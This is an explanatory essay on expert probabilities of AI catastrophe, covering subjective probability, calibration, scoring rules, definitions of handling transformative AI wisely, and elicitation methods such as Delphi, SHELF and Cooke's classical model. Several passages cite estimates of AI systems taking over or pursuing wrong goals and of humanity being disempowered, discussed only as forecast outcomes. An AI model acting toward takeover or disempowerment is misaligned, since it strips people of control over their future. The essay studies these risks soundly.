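# Expert probabilities that humanity will handle transformative AI wisely: how they are obtained and how far they can be trusted

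## What it means to put a probability on humanity's future with AI

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, company heads and forecasters often state, as a percentage, how likely they think it is that humanity will come through its arrival well or badly. The best known of these percentages is p(doom), short for "probability of doom", which is a person's probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable disaster. The term has no fixed meaning. Some speakers mean literal extinction, as *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) points out, while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control over society. None of these outcomes is quite the same as humanity handling AI unwisely, because luck also affects whether a disaster happens. But interviewers and survey designers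 have mostly asked about disaster, so most of the available percentages are probabilities of disaster.

In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. He had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first stage of training a large model. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment science (the attempt to make AI systems act in line with human goals), replied that Coxon was right and wrote, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to find one. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) reproduces Hubinger's post in full.

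That same week Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and pioneer of neural networks, told the BBC that 10% was "not unreasonable" and then that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes both remarks. Hinton also called a figure of only 1% foolish, according to 凤凰网's Chinese account of the interview, *AI教父”辛顿：AI灾难越来越近，10%概率灭掉人类不是危言耸听* (2026). In August he had told CNN that anyone who offers such a probability is making a wild guess from gut feeling, though he had also given his own estimate of 10% to 20%.

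Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wanted such predictions to stop. He said on a podcast later that month that the 10% was "not grounded on science" and that a number does not become scientific because a scientist says it (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). The journalist Amanda Shendruk had made a similar complaint a week before, writing that the figure sounds scientific and lends authority to a claim with no data behind it (Shendruk, 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). Hinton replied to Huang that he had not predicted anything specific but was pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would get on a bus after hearing it had a 10% chance of crashing (Constantin, 2026, *‘We’re creating alien beings’*).

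Hinton and Huang both accept that the 10% was not calculated. They disagree about whether a number can mean something without a calculation behind it, and the answer depends on what a probability is.

### Frequencies and degrees of belief

In one sense, a probability is an observed frequency. A transport authority can calculate the probability of a bus crash by dividing the number of crashes by the number of journeys. Hinton's bus example is persuasive because such records exist for buses. We have no record of earlier civilisations that built transformative AI, so we cannot calculate what share of them ended badly. If probability could only mean frequency, Hubinger's statement would be meaningless and Huang's objection would be decisive.

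The other sense is subjective probability, a number from 0 to 1 that states how confident a person is that something is true or will happen. Frank Ramsey in the 1920s and Bruno de Finetti in the 1930s defined it precisely in terms of betting. Suppose a ticket pays one dollar if governments sign a treaty on superintelligence by 2030 and nothing otherwise. A person's probability for the treaty is the price, in dollars, at which she would be equally willing to buy or sell the ticket. If that price is 30 cents, her probability is 30%, and her odds are 7 to 3 against.

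Her prices for the treaty ticket and for a ticket that pays a dollar if there is no treaty must add up to one dollar. Otherwise, a trader can guarantee her a loss. If she pays 30 cents for the first and 80 cents for the second, she has spent 1.10 dollars on two tickets of which exactly one will pay, so she loses 10 cents whatever governments do. If her prices are 30 and 60 cents, a trader can buy both tickets from her for 90 cents and collect a dollar, and she again loses 10 cents. Probabilities that rule out a sure loss are called coherent, and coherence amounts to obeying the ordinary rules of probability.

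Another of those rules, which applies directly to p(doom), is that a broader event can never be less likely than a narrower one it includes. Extinction by 2036 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100, and extinction alone cannot be more probable than "extinction or the collapse of society". People easily lose sight of this, as in the reporting of Hinton's 10% to 20%. Constantin gives it as the chance that AI wipes out humanity in the coming decades, and Scribner as the chance that AI causes societal collapse. A person could give the same number for both only if they believed that collapse without extinction had almost no chance of happening.

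Bets are a poor way to measure how likely someone thinks human extinction is. A ticket that pays out if everyone dies is worthless to its holder, and a bet on survival doesn't work either. Suppose someone can choose between a prize if humanity survives to 2036 and the same prize if a ball drawn from an urn is white, where 90 of the 100 balls are white. She can enjoy either prize only if humanity survives, and in that case she is certain to win the first but has only a 90% chance of winning the second. She should choose the first whether she thinks extinction has a 1% chance or a 50% chance, so we can't infer her probability from her choice.

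We can avoid this problem by dropping the prize and asking the expert which seems more likely to her, that AI kills everyone by 2036 or that she draws a red ball from an urn in which ten of the hundred balls are red. She changes the number of red balls until the two seem equally likely, and the share of red balls is then her probability. People also make looser comparisons, without an urn or a percentage. Scribner notes that Yann LeCun, a prominent AI researcher who considers every guess about p(doom) wild, still ranks doom as much less likely than a nuclear holocaust.

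Hinton's remarks make better sense as a description of a wide range. He said that 10% is reasonable, that 1% is foolish and that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, which together imply a lower bound somewhere above 1%. Hubinger's ">10%" is also a lower bound. Read literally, it is consistent with a belief of 11% or 90%.

Even a rough probability can be used in calculations. The mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that he does not know how worried to be, but he calculates that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million. The figure is a world population of a little over eight billion multiplied by 0.001, which treats the 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point. If the reduction were instead 0.1% of an existing 10% risk, the answer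 would be about 800,000.

Coherence is a weak requirement, though. Someone who puts the probability of extinction at one in a million and someone who thinks it nearly certain can both be coherent. We can choose between them only by testing their estimates against events.

### Calibration and scoring

A single probability strictly between 0 and 1 can hardly ever be shown wrong, because a person who says 10% has allowed for the event happening and for it not happening. A long run of probabilities can be checked for calibration, which is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If a person is well calibrated, about 70% of the things to which she gives 70% should happen, and about 20 of the 200 things to which she gives 10%. This checks the person who supplies the numbers, and it works even when each event is unique.

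A forecaster can be well calibrated but lack discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, Anna forecasts a 30% chance of rain every morning. She is perfectly calibrated, but her forecast doesn't help anyone decide whether to carry an umbrella. Ben says 90% before every wet day and 60% before every dry one. He is badly calibrated, since it never rains when he says 60%, but his forecasts separate wet days from dry ones perfectly. Discrimination is harder to achieve than calibration, because anyone who noticed Ben's habit could correct his numbers, while no correction would make Anna's informative.

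A scoring rule is a formula that scores a probability against what happened. The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared error (p − x)², where p is the stated probability and x is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better. Anna's average is 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Ben's is 0.3 × 0.1² + 0.7 × 0.6² = 0.255, slightly worse than the 0.25 he would get by saying 50% every day. A third forecaster who says 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones averages 0.01. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, so a forecaster needs both to do well.

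The logarithmic score is the negative logarithm of the probability a person gave to what happened, and lower is again better. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 10% chance, another gives it 0.1%, and it happens. With natural logarithms, the first scores 2.30 and the second 6.91, while their Brier scores, 0.81 and 0.998, are much closer together. Anyone who had said 0% would have an infinitely bad logarithmic score. The choice of rule therefore matters a good deal for rare disasters, where informed people may differ over whether the chance is one in ten or one in a thousand.

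### Who gives the numbers

Domain experts, such as Hubinger and Coxon, are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. They may see systems before release, and they know which safety problems are still unsolved, which outsiders can only infer. But an alignment researcher has no special insight into what legislatures or rival governments will do. People may also enter the field because they already worry about AI, and what they say in public may differ from what they think. Coxon claims that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express fear in private. If so, published figures would be too low. Huang suspects the opposite, that some of the alarm serves to drum up business for the cybersecurity industry, though he has his own stake because he sells the chips AI runs on.

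Superforecasters are people with top records in past forecasting tournaments. The term comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who had found that expert commentators were often too vague to be held to account. His remedy, in Harford's summary, was to tie each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Superforecasters tend to start from how often similar things have happened and revise in small steps as news arrives. They earned their records mostly on questions about the next year or two, and we don't yet know whether their skill carries over to a technology without precedent.

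The general public has neither advantage, and many people will have given the matter little thought before being surveyed. Still, the outcome depends partly on what voters will tolerate and what workers and consumers will accept, and ordinary people's own attitudes are evidence of both. Averaging many answers also cancels errors, as long as they don't all lean the same way. The Forecasting Research Institute surveys all three groups in its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025.

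AI systems have recently joined them as a fourth kind of respondent. Tetlock is part of a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, which uses AI systems as forecasters. Harford reports that their forecasts put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people by 2050 at less than 5%. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has put p(doom) at 99.99%. These estimates differ partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because the three figures don't all refer to the same event.

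### What makes this question harder than the weather

Hubinger's sentence was short and fairly exact, but others still changed it when they repeated it. Maxwell's headline dropped the "more than", and the article's opening added the condition "without proper safeguards", which was not in Hubinger's post. Shendruk gave Hubinger's deadline as 2030, which is about six years too early and close to Coxon's. 凤凰网 credited the figure to Coxon. The word "doom" is much less exact, so two people who both put its probability at 15% may have quite different futures in mind. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, defines a catastrophic risk as one that affects about a tenth of the world's population but allows recovery, and an existential risk as one from which humanity could never regain its full potential. Existential risks therefore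 include both extinction and a permanent totalitarian regime under which billions of people go on living.

The outcome also depends on choices that nobody has made yet, and unlike the weather, governments and AI companies might respond to the forecast. Hinton expects countries to cooperate eventually, because none of them wants AI to displace humanity, and his only doubt is whether they will act in time. Any overall probability includes a guess about what governments and companies will do. Suppose two people agree that the chance of catastrophe is 3% with a strong treaty and 15% without one. If the first thinks a treaty is 80% likely, her total is 0.8 × 3% + 0.2 × 15% = 5.4%. If the second thinks it is 20% likely, his is 12.6%. They disagree only about politics, but a reader couldn't tell that from the two totals. An alarming estimate may also make a treaty more likely, so if no catastrophe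 followed, that would not prove the estimate was too high.

Finally, it may never be possible to score the forecast. Harford, who doubts that p(doom) is a useful way to open the conversation, observes that setting a deadline and waiting fails as a method when one of the outcomes leaves nobody to do the scoring. Only survival can be recorded, and it is weak evidence. Suppose an observer trusts two forecasters equally, one who gives a 10% chance that humanity will not survive to 2036 and one who gives 0.1%. If humanity does survive, the observer should favour the second forecaster by 52.6% to 47.4%, because the first gave survival a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.999. Ten years of waiting would have moved the balance by less than three percentage points. Smaller disasters are easier to learn from, which is why the Automatic AI Risks Outlook also asks its forecasters about losses of a billion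 pounds or a thousand lives. Even survival would not settle whether humanity had acted wisely, because people could still disagree about whether good judgement or good luck had preserved it.

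## What would count as handling transformative AI wisely

When people hope that humanity will come through the arrival of transformative AI well, they may be hoping for any of four things:

- No extinction: some humans remain alive.
- No existential catastrophe: humanity survives and also keeps its long-term prospects.
- A good long-term future: humanity goes on to do well with those prospects.
- Sound decisions: humanity chooses sensibly about AI, given what people could have known at the time.

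A good long-term future requires avoiding existential catastrophe, which requires avoiding extinction. Sound decisions are neither necessary nor sufficient for any of these outcomes, because humanity could decide well and still die out, or decide badly and flourish.

One person can give very different probabilities for different bad outcomes, each of which could accurately be reported as their p(doom). The alignment researcher Paul Christiano listed his in "My views on 'doom'" (2023), which *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* reproduces. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, of which 15% was for systems that humans build and 7% for smarter systems that AI builds later. He gave a 20% chance that most humans die within ten years of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, with 11% coming from a takeover and 9% from other causes, such as a more destructive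 war. He gave a 46% chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future within the same ten years. This is the sum of the 22%, the 9% and a further 15% for other failures, such as a permanent dystopia or "unwise commitments".

We also can't treat the remaining 54% as his probability of a good future. A reader objected that some futures are neither good nor irreversibly ruined. The reader's example was a dictator who uses AI to rule for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another chance. People with a low p(doom) may also expect a disappointing future. *Against If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies*, a reply to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives a 2.6% chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone, and about an 8% chance that people use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways. Yet according to the essay, most of the value that humanity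 stands to lose is at risk from outcomes other than extinction.

### Good results and good decisions

At best, subtracting p(doom) from 100% gives the probability of a good result. This table shows the coherent beliefs of a hypothetical person who, for simplicity, sorts all futures into good and bad.

| | Good result | Bad result | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wise decisions | 35% | 5% | 40% |
| Unwise decisions | 35% | 25% | 60% |
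| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

Her p(doom) is 30%, so she gives a good result a 70% chance, but she gives wise decisions only a 40% chance. In half of the good futures she foresees, humanity decides unwisely and gets lucky. In her table, wise decisions lead to a good result 87.5% of the time (35 out of 40) and unwise ones 58.3% of the time (35 out of 60), so she does think that deciding well helps.

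Let g be the probability of a good result, w the probability of wise decisions, a the chance of success after wise decisions, and b the chance of success after unwise ones. Then g = wa + (1 − w)b, so w = (g − b)/(a − b). Suppose a second person agrees with her that g is 70% and a is 87.5%, but thinks unwise decisions would succeed only 20% of the time. His probability of wisdom has to be (0.70 − 0.20)/(0.875 − 0.20), or about 74%. He has the same p(doom) as she does but a much higher probability of wisdom, because he thinks unwise decisions are less likely to succeed.

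Informed people disagree about how likely humanity is to survive by luck. Yudkowsky and Soares think that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone will almost certainly die. On their view b is nearly zero, and survival would be strong evidence that humanity had chosen well. *Success without dignity* argues that there is a nontrivial chance of avoiding takeover even if the research fields and communities that work on misaligned AI hardly grow from their present size. Christiano, replying to a reader, guessed that there was about a 50% chance that AI systems built by humans would take over if nobody tried to prevent it, compared with 15% given the efforts he expects. He added that "no effort" may not be a coherent possibility. A company trying to sell a working product would indeed do some safety work anyway.

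### Outcome bias

If the future goes well, people will probably think the decisions were better than they were. Psychologists call this outcome bias. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions and asked them to rate the quality of the thinking from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decides to perform a bypass operation on a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. The operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it.

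The decision looks reasonable. If the figure of 70 applies to patients who survive the surgery, the operation raises his expected remaining life from 10 years to 0.92 × 15 = 13.8 years and also frees him of pain. Students who read that the operation succeeded rated the decision 0.85 on average. When they read that the man had died, they rated the same decision −0.05. The average gap across all seven matched pairs of cases was 0.70 points, although students who were asked said outcomes should not count.

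The original study had only twenty students, and each saw both versions, so some remembered their earlier rating and repeated it. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one version. The gap between ratings after success and after failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. The gap was 0.64 even among participants who said that outcomes should be ignored.

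An outcome can still be legitimate evidence of how good a decision was when the person judging doesn't know what the decision makers knew. In the table above, someone who learns only that the result was bad should lower the probability of wisdom from 40% to 5/30, about 17%, and someone who learns only that it was good should raise it to 50%. Baron and Hershey accept inferences like these and note that outcomes are most useful when decision makers have a motive to mislead their evaluators. An AI company may well have such a motive after an accident. But once investigators have the company's test results, internal warnings and risk estimates, they learn nothing more about the quality of the decision from the accident itself.

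They would also have to guard against hindsight bias, which Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated in 1975. People who know how something turned out overestimate how predictable it was. The bias matters for any definition of wisdom that depends on what people could have known at the time, because a risk that looks obvious in 2050 may not have been obvious in 2030.

### Hard cases

Handling transformative AI wisely can be defined as humanity making sound collective decisions about it, given what people could have known at the time. This standard is stricter than judging decisions by what people knew, because a company that skips a safety test can't excuse itself by saying it never saw the result.

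If several companies raced to build superintelligence, skipped most of their tests, and ended up with a system that was kind to everyone, their decisions would still have been unwise despite the good result. If researchers later proved that systems of this type could never have become dangerous, that would count in the companies' favor only if they had good evidence of it when they chose to race.

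In the opposite case, governments carefully pause the development of powerful AI, and six years later an engineered pandemic that the AI would have prevented destroys civilisation. The governments were wise but unlucky if they had estimated the risk of such a pandemic and reasonably judged that the pause was still worth it. If they never considered what else might go wrong while they waited, they were less careful than they seemed.

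One of the best-known expert surveys would count that pandemic as an AI catastrophe. In August 2020, Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett sent questions to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied. They defined an existential catastrophe due to AI as one that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. A commenter on their report, *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, complained that this lumps together the risk of using too much AI and the risk of using too little. One of the three who ran the survey confirmed that it does. He defended the choice, arguing that different decisions about AI would have avoided the catastrophe in both cases, but conceded that the instructions should have said that the definition covers both.

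If nobody ever builds transformative AI, whether that counts as handling it wisely depends on the reason. Humanity might weigh the dangers and refuse, which could be the wisest decision available or an overcautious one that leaves people dying of curable diseases. If the technology turns out to be impossible, humanity never faced the choice. It is better to ask about futures in which people *could* build transformative AI than only about those in which someone does, because the narrower question excludes every future in which humanity wisely declined. However, it is harder to check whether people could build it than whether someone has.

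Good rule imposed by a few people is another awkward case. Suppose the executives of an AI company use their systems to take over the government and then rule mildly and competently. They may have reasoned well, and their subjects may be better off, but humanity didn't make these decisions, so the word "collective" in the definition excludes the case. Someone who cares only about the quality of choices, whoever makes them, would want to delete that word. The reader who proposed the thousand-year dictatorship came close to making a more practical objection, which is that allowing such rule seems like a bad bet because whether the future is ruined then depends on the psychology of one person or a small group.

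Finally, people might lose control over AI and approve of losing it. In a survey of attendees at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a meeting of people who work on such risks, the median probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100" was 25%, but respondents understood disempowerment in different ways. One would not count a future in which considered human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they exist today were gone. Another made an exception for a successor species that humanity had deliberately put in charge and that kept many of our values. A third put extinction below 10% and thought permanent disempowerment was a significant possibility but might not make the future bad. A fourth wondered how much control most people have over their time even now.

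If voters handed government over to AI after a long public debate, the third respondent could call it disempowerment and the second might not, even if both expected the same events. *Quick polls on AGI doom* handles this better. Respondents first give a probability for disempowerment without mass loss of life, then an overall p(doom). The overall figure need not be the sum of the parts, so respondents can leave peaceful disempowerment out of doom. Under the definition of wise navigation, the handover would be sound if people understood what they were giving up and had good reason to expect it to go well. Their approval afterwards would be weak evidence that it was sound, since the AI might have shaped that approval.

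### What existing questions leave out

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, came fairly close to asking about wisdom in May 2021, when he sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk and got 44 replies. He first asked for the probability that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research. The median answer was 20%. He then asked for the probability that this would happen because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended, and the median answer was 30%.

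The first question is about a human failing, but Bensinger set a very high standard for "enough" safety research. He asked respondents to compare the real future with one in which ten thousand top researchers, running as computer emulations of human brains, had worked on safety for the equivalent of 200 years. Humanity can't do that much research, so falling short of it isn't unwise. Research is also only one of many things people have to get right. One respondent answered 20% to the first question and 90% to the second, explaining that safety research was necessary but that humanity needed a far wider range of efforts. Another, who gave 26% and 66%, pointed out that even if researchers solve the problem, the company that builds the AI might apply the solution badly or not at all.

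Bensinger's second question leaves out harm from bad intentions, since an AI that faithfully helps a tyrant does what the person deploying it wanted. A respondent who answered 56% noticed this and said the figure would fall to 38% on a literal reading, because the world might be better off when AI disobeys such people. Another gave 50% on a broad reading but preferred 15% on a narrower one. The broad reading seemed to include futures in which nobody builds advanced AI, so AI fails to deliver a near-perfect future only because it isn't capable enough.

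Clarke, Carlier and Schuett used a definition wide enough to include tyrants. They asked researchers to assume that an AI catastrophe had happened and to divide the probability among possible causes. The median respondent gave a total of 50% to three scenarios in which AI systems pursue the wrong goals. The rest went to war, deliberate misuse and causes that the survey had not listed. This suggests that a question about misaligned AI alone would miss about half of what these researchers were worried about.

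All of these questions are still about bad outcomes and their causes, so they leave out reckless decisions that happen to end well and can include careful decisions that end badly. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI asks how good or bad the long-run outcome will be, so it also counts reckless decisions that turn out well as successes.

### A question that a clairvoyant could answer

Ronald Howard, one of the founders of decision analysis, proposed a test for whether a question is clear enough to deserve a probability. His clarity test, which others call the clairvoyance test, involves an imaginary clairvoyant who can see every future newspaper and instrument reading but has no judgement of her own. A question passes if she can answer it without asking what it means. Howard writes in *Decision Analysis* (1988) that the purpose is to make sure we know what we are talking about. European food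 safety assessors work to a similar standard, under which experts should estimate only quantities that someone could in principle observe (*The principles and methods behind EFSA's Guidance on Uncertainty Analysis*).

"Will any humans be alive in 2100?" comes close to passing, though the clairvoyant might ask whether a digital copy of a person counts. "Will humanity be permanently disempowered?" fails, as the Summit answers show. Bensinger's phrase "drastically less than it could have been" fails because the clairvoyant knows only what will happen, not what would have happened if people had acted differently.

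A question about wisdom could pass if its writer replaced the word with things people can observe. For example, will all of these statements be true on 31 December 2035?

- The United States, China and the European Union each have a law in force that forbids a developer to deploy any AI model trained with more than 10²⁷ operations until an assessor independent of the developer has published a safety report on it.
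- A treaty in force between the three lets inspectors enter any data centre that draws more than 500 megawatts.
- Since the start of 2032, no developer has deployed a model that failed such an assessment.

The clairvoyant would still need definitions of how to count operations and whether a company's internal use is deployment, but then she could answer. Her answer could be "no" even if humanity acted wisely. Governments might ban the training of large models and so have no reason to pass a law on assessing them. Developers might learn to build transformative AI with fewer than 10²⁷ operations, and sensible regulators would then abandon the threshold. She could also answer "yes" when humanity had acted foolishly, if the assessors were incompetent or the three governments used their own AI to make themselves impossible to remove. The statements also leave out who benefits from AI, what happens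 after 2035 and much else that a wise humanity would care about. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes good proxies for long-run outcomes as "elusive", and good proxies for wisdom are no easier to find.

Such indicators are still useful as evidence. The person in the table thinks wisdom is 40% likely. Suppose she sees a 60% chance that all three statements come true if humanity is wise, and a 10% chance if it isn't. Her probability of a "yes" is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 30%. A "yes" would raise her probability of wisdom to 0.24/0.30 = 80%, and a "no" would lower it to 0.16/0.70, about 23%. She would learn a lot from the answer, but it would be a mistake to report her 30% as the probability that humanity will be wise.

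In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 AI experts and 3 superforecasters to find indicators of this kind. They produced 75 forecasting questions and measured how informative the answer to each would be about whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. Someone could build a similar set for wisdom. But while the clairvoyant could recognise extinction, she would still need a definition of wisdom, however many indicators of it she had.

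Another approach is to ask forecasters whether at least seven of ten historians, drawn by lot from a named academy in 2050, will rate humanity's main decisions about AI as sound. The clairvoyant could answer by looking up the vote, though the question couldn't be resolved if there were no historians left to vote. Forecasters would also be predicting the opinions of historians who had lived through the outcome, and Aiyer and colleagues give us reason to expect the outcome to sway even those who try to ignore it.

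Some disagreements about wisdom would remain even if everyone had the clairvoyant's knowledge. Suppose a government can deploy an AI system that has a 2% chance of killing all eight billion people and will otherwise prevent 300 million deaths from disease. The expected number of deaths from the risk is 160 million, so a person who counts only people now living may think deployment sound. A person who also counts the generations that extinction would prevent, or who thinks no government may take such a risk with other people's lives, will think it reckless. They disagree even though they accept the same facts, including the odds. If both estimated the probability that humanity will handle AI wisely, we could compare their estimates only after asking what each counts as wise.

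## Procedures for drawing out expert probabilities, and for rewarding honesty when no answer will come

Once a question is clear, an analyst can ask each expert for a probability once, let the experts read one another's reasons and revise, bring them together to talk, or test them on questions whose answers she already knows. She also has to give them a reason to think hard and say what they believe. Paying for accuracy can do this for questions about elections or the weather, but not for questions about human extinction, so researchers have looked for other ways to reward honesty.

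### Surveys, Delphi, IDEA and SHELF

The cheapest procedure is the one-off survey. The analyst sends the same questions to everyone on a list and reports the median (the middle answer). Bensinger did this, as did Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. Respondents answer alone, so no senior colleague can sway them, but the analyst can't correct anyone who misreads a question or know how the people who didn't reply would have answered. Only 44 of the 117 people Bensinger contacted replied, and the 73 missing answers could have put the median for the whole group anywhere from 0% to 100%.

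Choosing the median also affects the reported result. If five experts answer 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 90%, the median is 5% and the mean is 21%. The median would still be 5% if the most worried expert lowered her answer from 90% to 11%.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Experts write down their estimates and reasons privately. An analyst circulates these without names, and the experts revise their answers. They repeat this for a fixed number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. In an early experiment, RAND asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. Their first answers differed by a factor of 100 and their last by a factor of about two. This convergence doesn't prove the last answers were better, because people may move towards the middle to avoid standing out.

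Anonymity is supposed to reduce that pressure. In late 2025, researchers ran a panel through three Delphi rounds on AI risks, and IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* credits the method with bringing out genuine disagreement. But experts who communicate only in writing can easily go several rounds without noticing that they mean different things by the same word.

The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which Mark Burgman, Anca Hanea and colleagues developed in Australia, adds a discussion among the experts. Each expert looks into the question alone and gives a lowest plausible probability, a highest plausible one and a best estimate. A facilitator shows the group all the answers without names and leads a discussion of why they differ. The experts, who do not have to agree, then make second estimates privately, and the analyst averages these.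 The respondents at the Summit on Existential Security who had different ideas of "disempowerment" would probably have discovered this in such a discussion, and could have settled on one meaning before answering again.

The statisticians Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan designed SHELF, the Sheffield Elicitation Framework, to help a small group of experts reach an agreed answer with a trained facilitator. The experts write down their judgements privately, and the facilitator draws each one as a curve for the group to compare. After a discussion, they agree on a single curve for what a rational, impartial observer would believe after listening to them. An expert who privately thinks the risk is 30% can therefore accept a group answer of 10% without giving up her own view. But a confident speaker, or one who runs a famous laboratory, may have too much influence on what the others think this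 observer would believe.

### Cooke's classical model

Unlike these procedures, the classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke set out in a 1991 book, gives extra weight to experts who are usually right. The experts first answer seed questions whose answers only the analyst knows. For each question, an expert gives three numbers, which she thinks the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being below. These numbers divide the scale into four bands. If she is well calibrated, the true values should fall into them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

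Maria and Tom each answer 20 seed questions, so perfect calibration would put 1, 9, 9 and 1 of the true values in the four bands. Maria's counts are 2, 8, 9 and 1. Tom's are 3, 7, 7 and 3, which means six true values fell outside ranges he thought 90% likely to contain them.

To get the calibration score, the analyst first calculates how far the observed shares are from the ideal ones:

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

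Here sᵢ is the share of true values that fell in band i, and pᵢ is the share that should have. For Maria, D is 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45) = 0.022. Her other two bands are exactly right, so they add nothing. For Tom, D is 0.154. The analyst multiplies D by twice the number of questions, which gives 0.89 for Maria and 6.15 for Tom. She uses the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom to find the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. That probability is the calibration score, which is 0.83 for Maria and 0.10 for Tom.

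An expert could score well on calibration by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke added an information score:

I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the share of the whole scale that band i covers. An expert who spreads her probability evenly over the scale scores zero. On a scale from 0 to 100, Maria's three numbers are typically spaced like 20, 50 and 80, so she scores 0.23. Tom scores 1.15 because his are typically closer together, like 40, 50 and 60.

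Each expert's weight is proportional to the calibration score times the information score. The products are 0.187 for Maria and 0.120 for Tom, so she gets 61% of the weight and he gets 39%. Tom is five times as informative, but his calibration score is only about an eighth of hers. The analyst then asks for the forecast she wants, such as the probability that AI will have killed more than a million people by 2040. If Maria says 5% and Tom says 20%, the combined forecast is 0.61 × 5% + 0.39 × 20%, or about 11%. Equal weights would have given 12.5%. Analysts usually also set a minimum calibration score. A minimum of 0.2 would have excluded Tom, and many experts in real studies do far worse than he did.

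The classical model depends on good seed questions, which should test the same skill as the question of interest. We can judge a volcanologist's estimate of the next eruption partly by her estimates of past ones, but there are no past cases of managing transformative AI on which to test AI experts. An analyst could ask them about recent AI progress instead, since many of those answers are known. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters had underestimated recent progress more than AI experts had, and that the heads of AI companies had been only a little too optimistic. With these seed questions, the model might well give company heads the most weight. But someone can be good at predicting what AI will be able to do and bad at predicting whether governments will regulate it sensibly. Questions about earlier arms treaties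 or safety laws would come closer to testing that second skill, but experts may already know the outcomes.

Twenty seed questions also can't test very small probabilities. If events that an expert gives a 1% chance actually happen 3% of the time, there is a 54% chance that none of 20 such events happens, in which case the analyst will see nothing wrong. An expert's view of extinction may lie entirely in the tail of her distribution, where probabilities are this small.

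### Why nobody can collect on a forecast of extinction

Experts can be well calibrated and still not bother to think, or not say what they think. The usual remedy is to pay them with a *proper* scoring rule, which gives people their best expected score when they state their real beliefs. Under the Brier score, which is proper, a forecaster who believes an event is 10% likely expects a penalty of 0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.09 if she says 10%. If she says 0% or 20%, she expects a penalty of 0.10.

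An expert paid for the accuracy of her forecast of human extinction can collect only if extinction doesn't happen. Under a quadratic scoring rule, her penalty for reporting a probability p is then p², so she does best by reporting 0%, however likely she thinks extinction is. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the example of a manager who asks an employee how likely the firm is to go bankrupt next quarter and promises to pay her for accuracy when the quarter ends. The firm won't pay her if it goes bankrupt, so she does best by saying that bankruptcy is impossible.

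Forecasters can be paid for predicting distant events that humanity would survive, but the payment comes too late to motivate honesty. Suppose a forecaster is offered $1,000, minus $1,000 times her Brier score, for predicting whether a treaty on AI will be in force in 2100. If she thinks this is 10% likely, she earns an average of $10 more by saying so than by saying 0%. At 5% interest, $10 in 2100 is worth about 27 cents in 2026, and she will probably die before it is paid.

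Prediction markets, where people trade tickets that pay out if an event happens, have the same problems. Like a private bet, the price of a ticket on humanity's survival can't reveal traders' fear of extinction, and the delay before the payout distorts the price further. A trader who can earn 5% a year elsewhere should pay only about 64 cents for a ticket that pays a dollar in nine years if humanity survives, even if she is certain that it will. A reader who took that price for a probability would conclude that traders saw a 36% chance of extinction. Paying interest on the money that traders tie up could correct for the delay, but not for the hidden fear.

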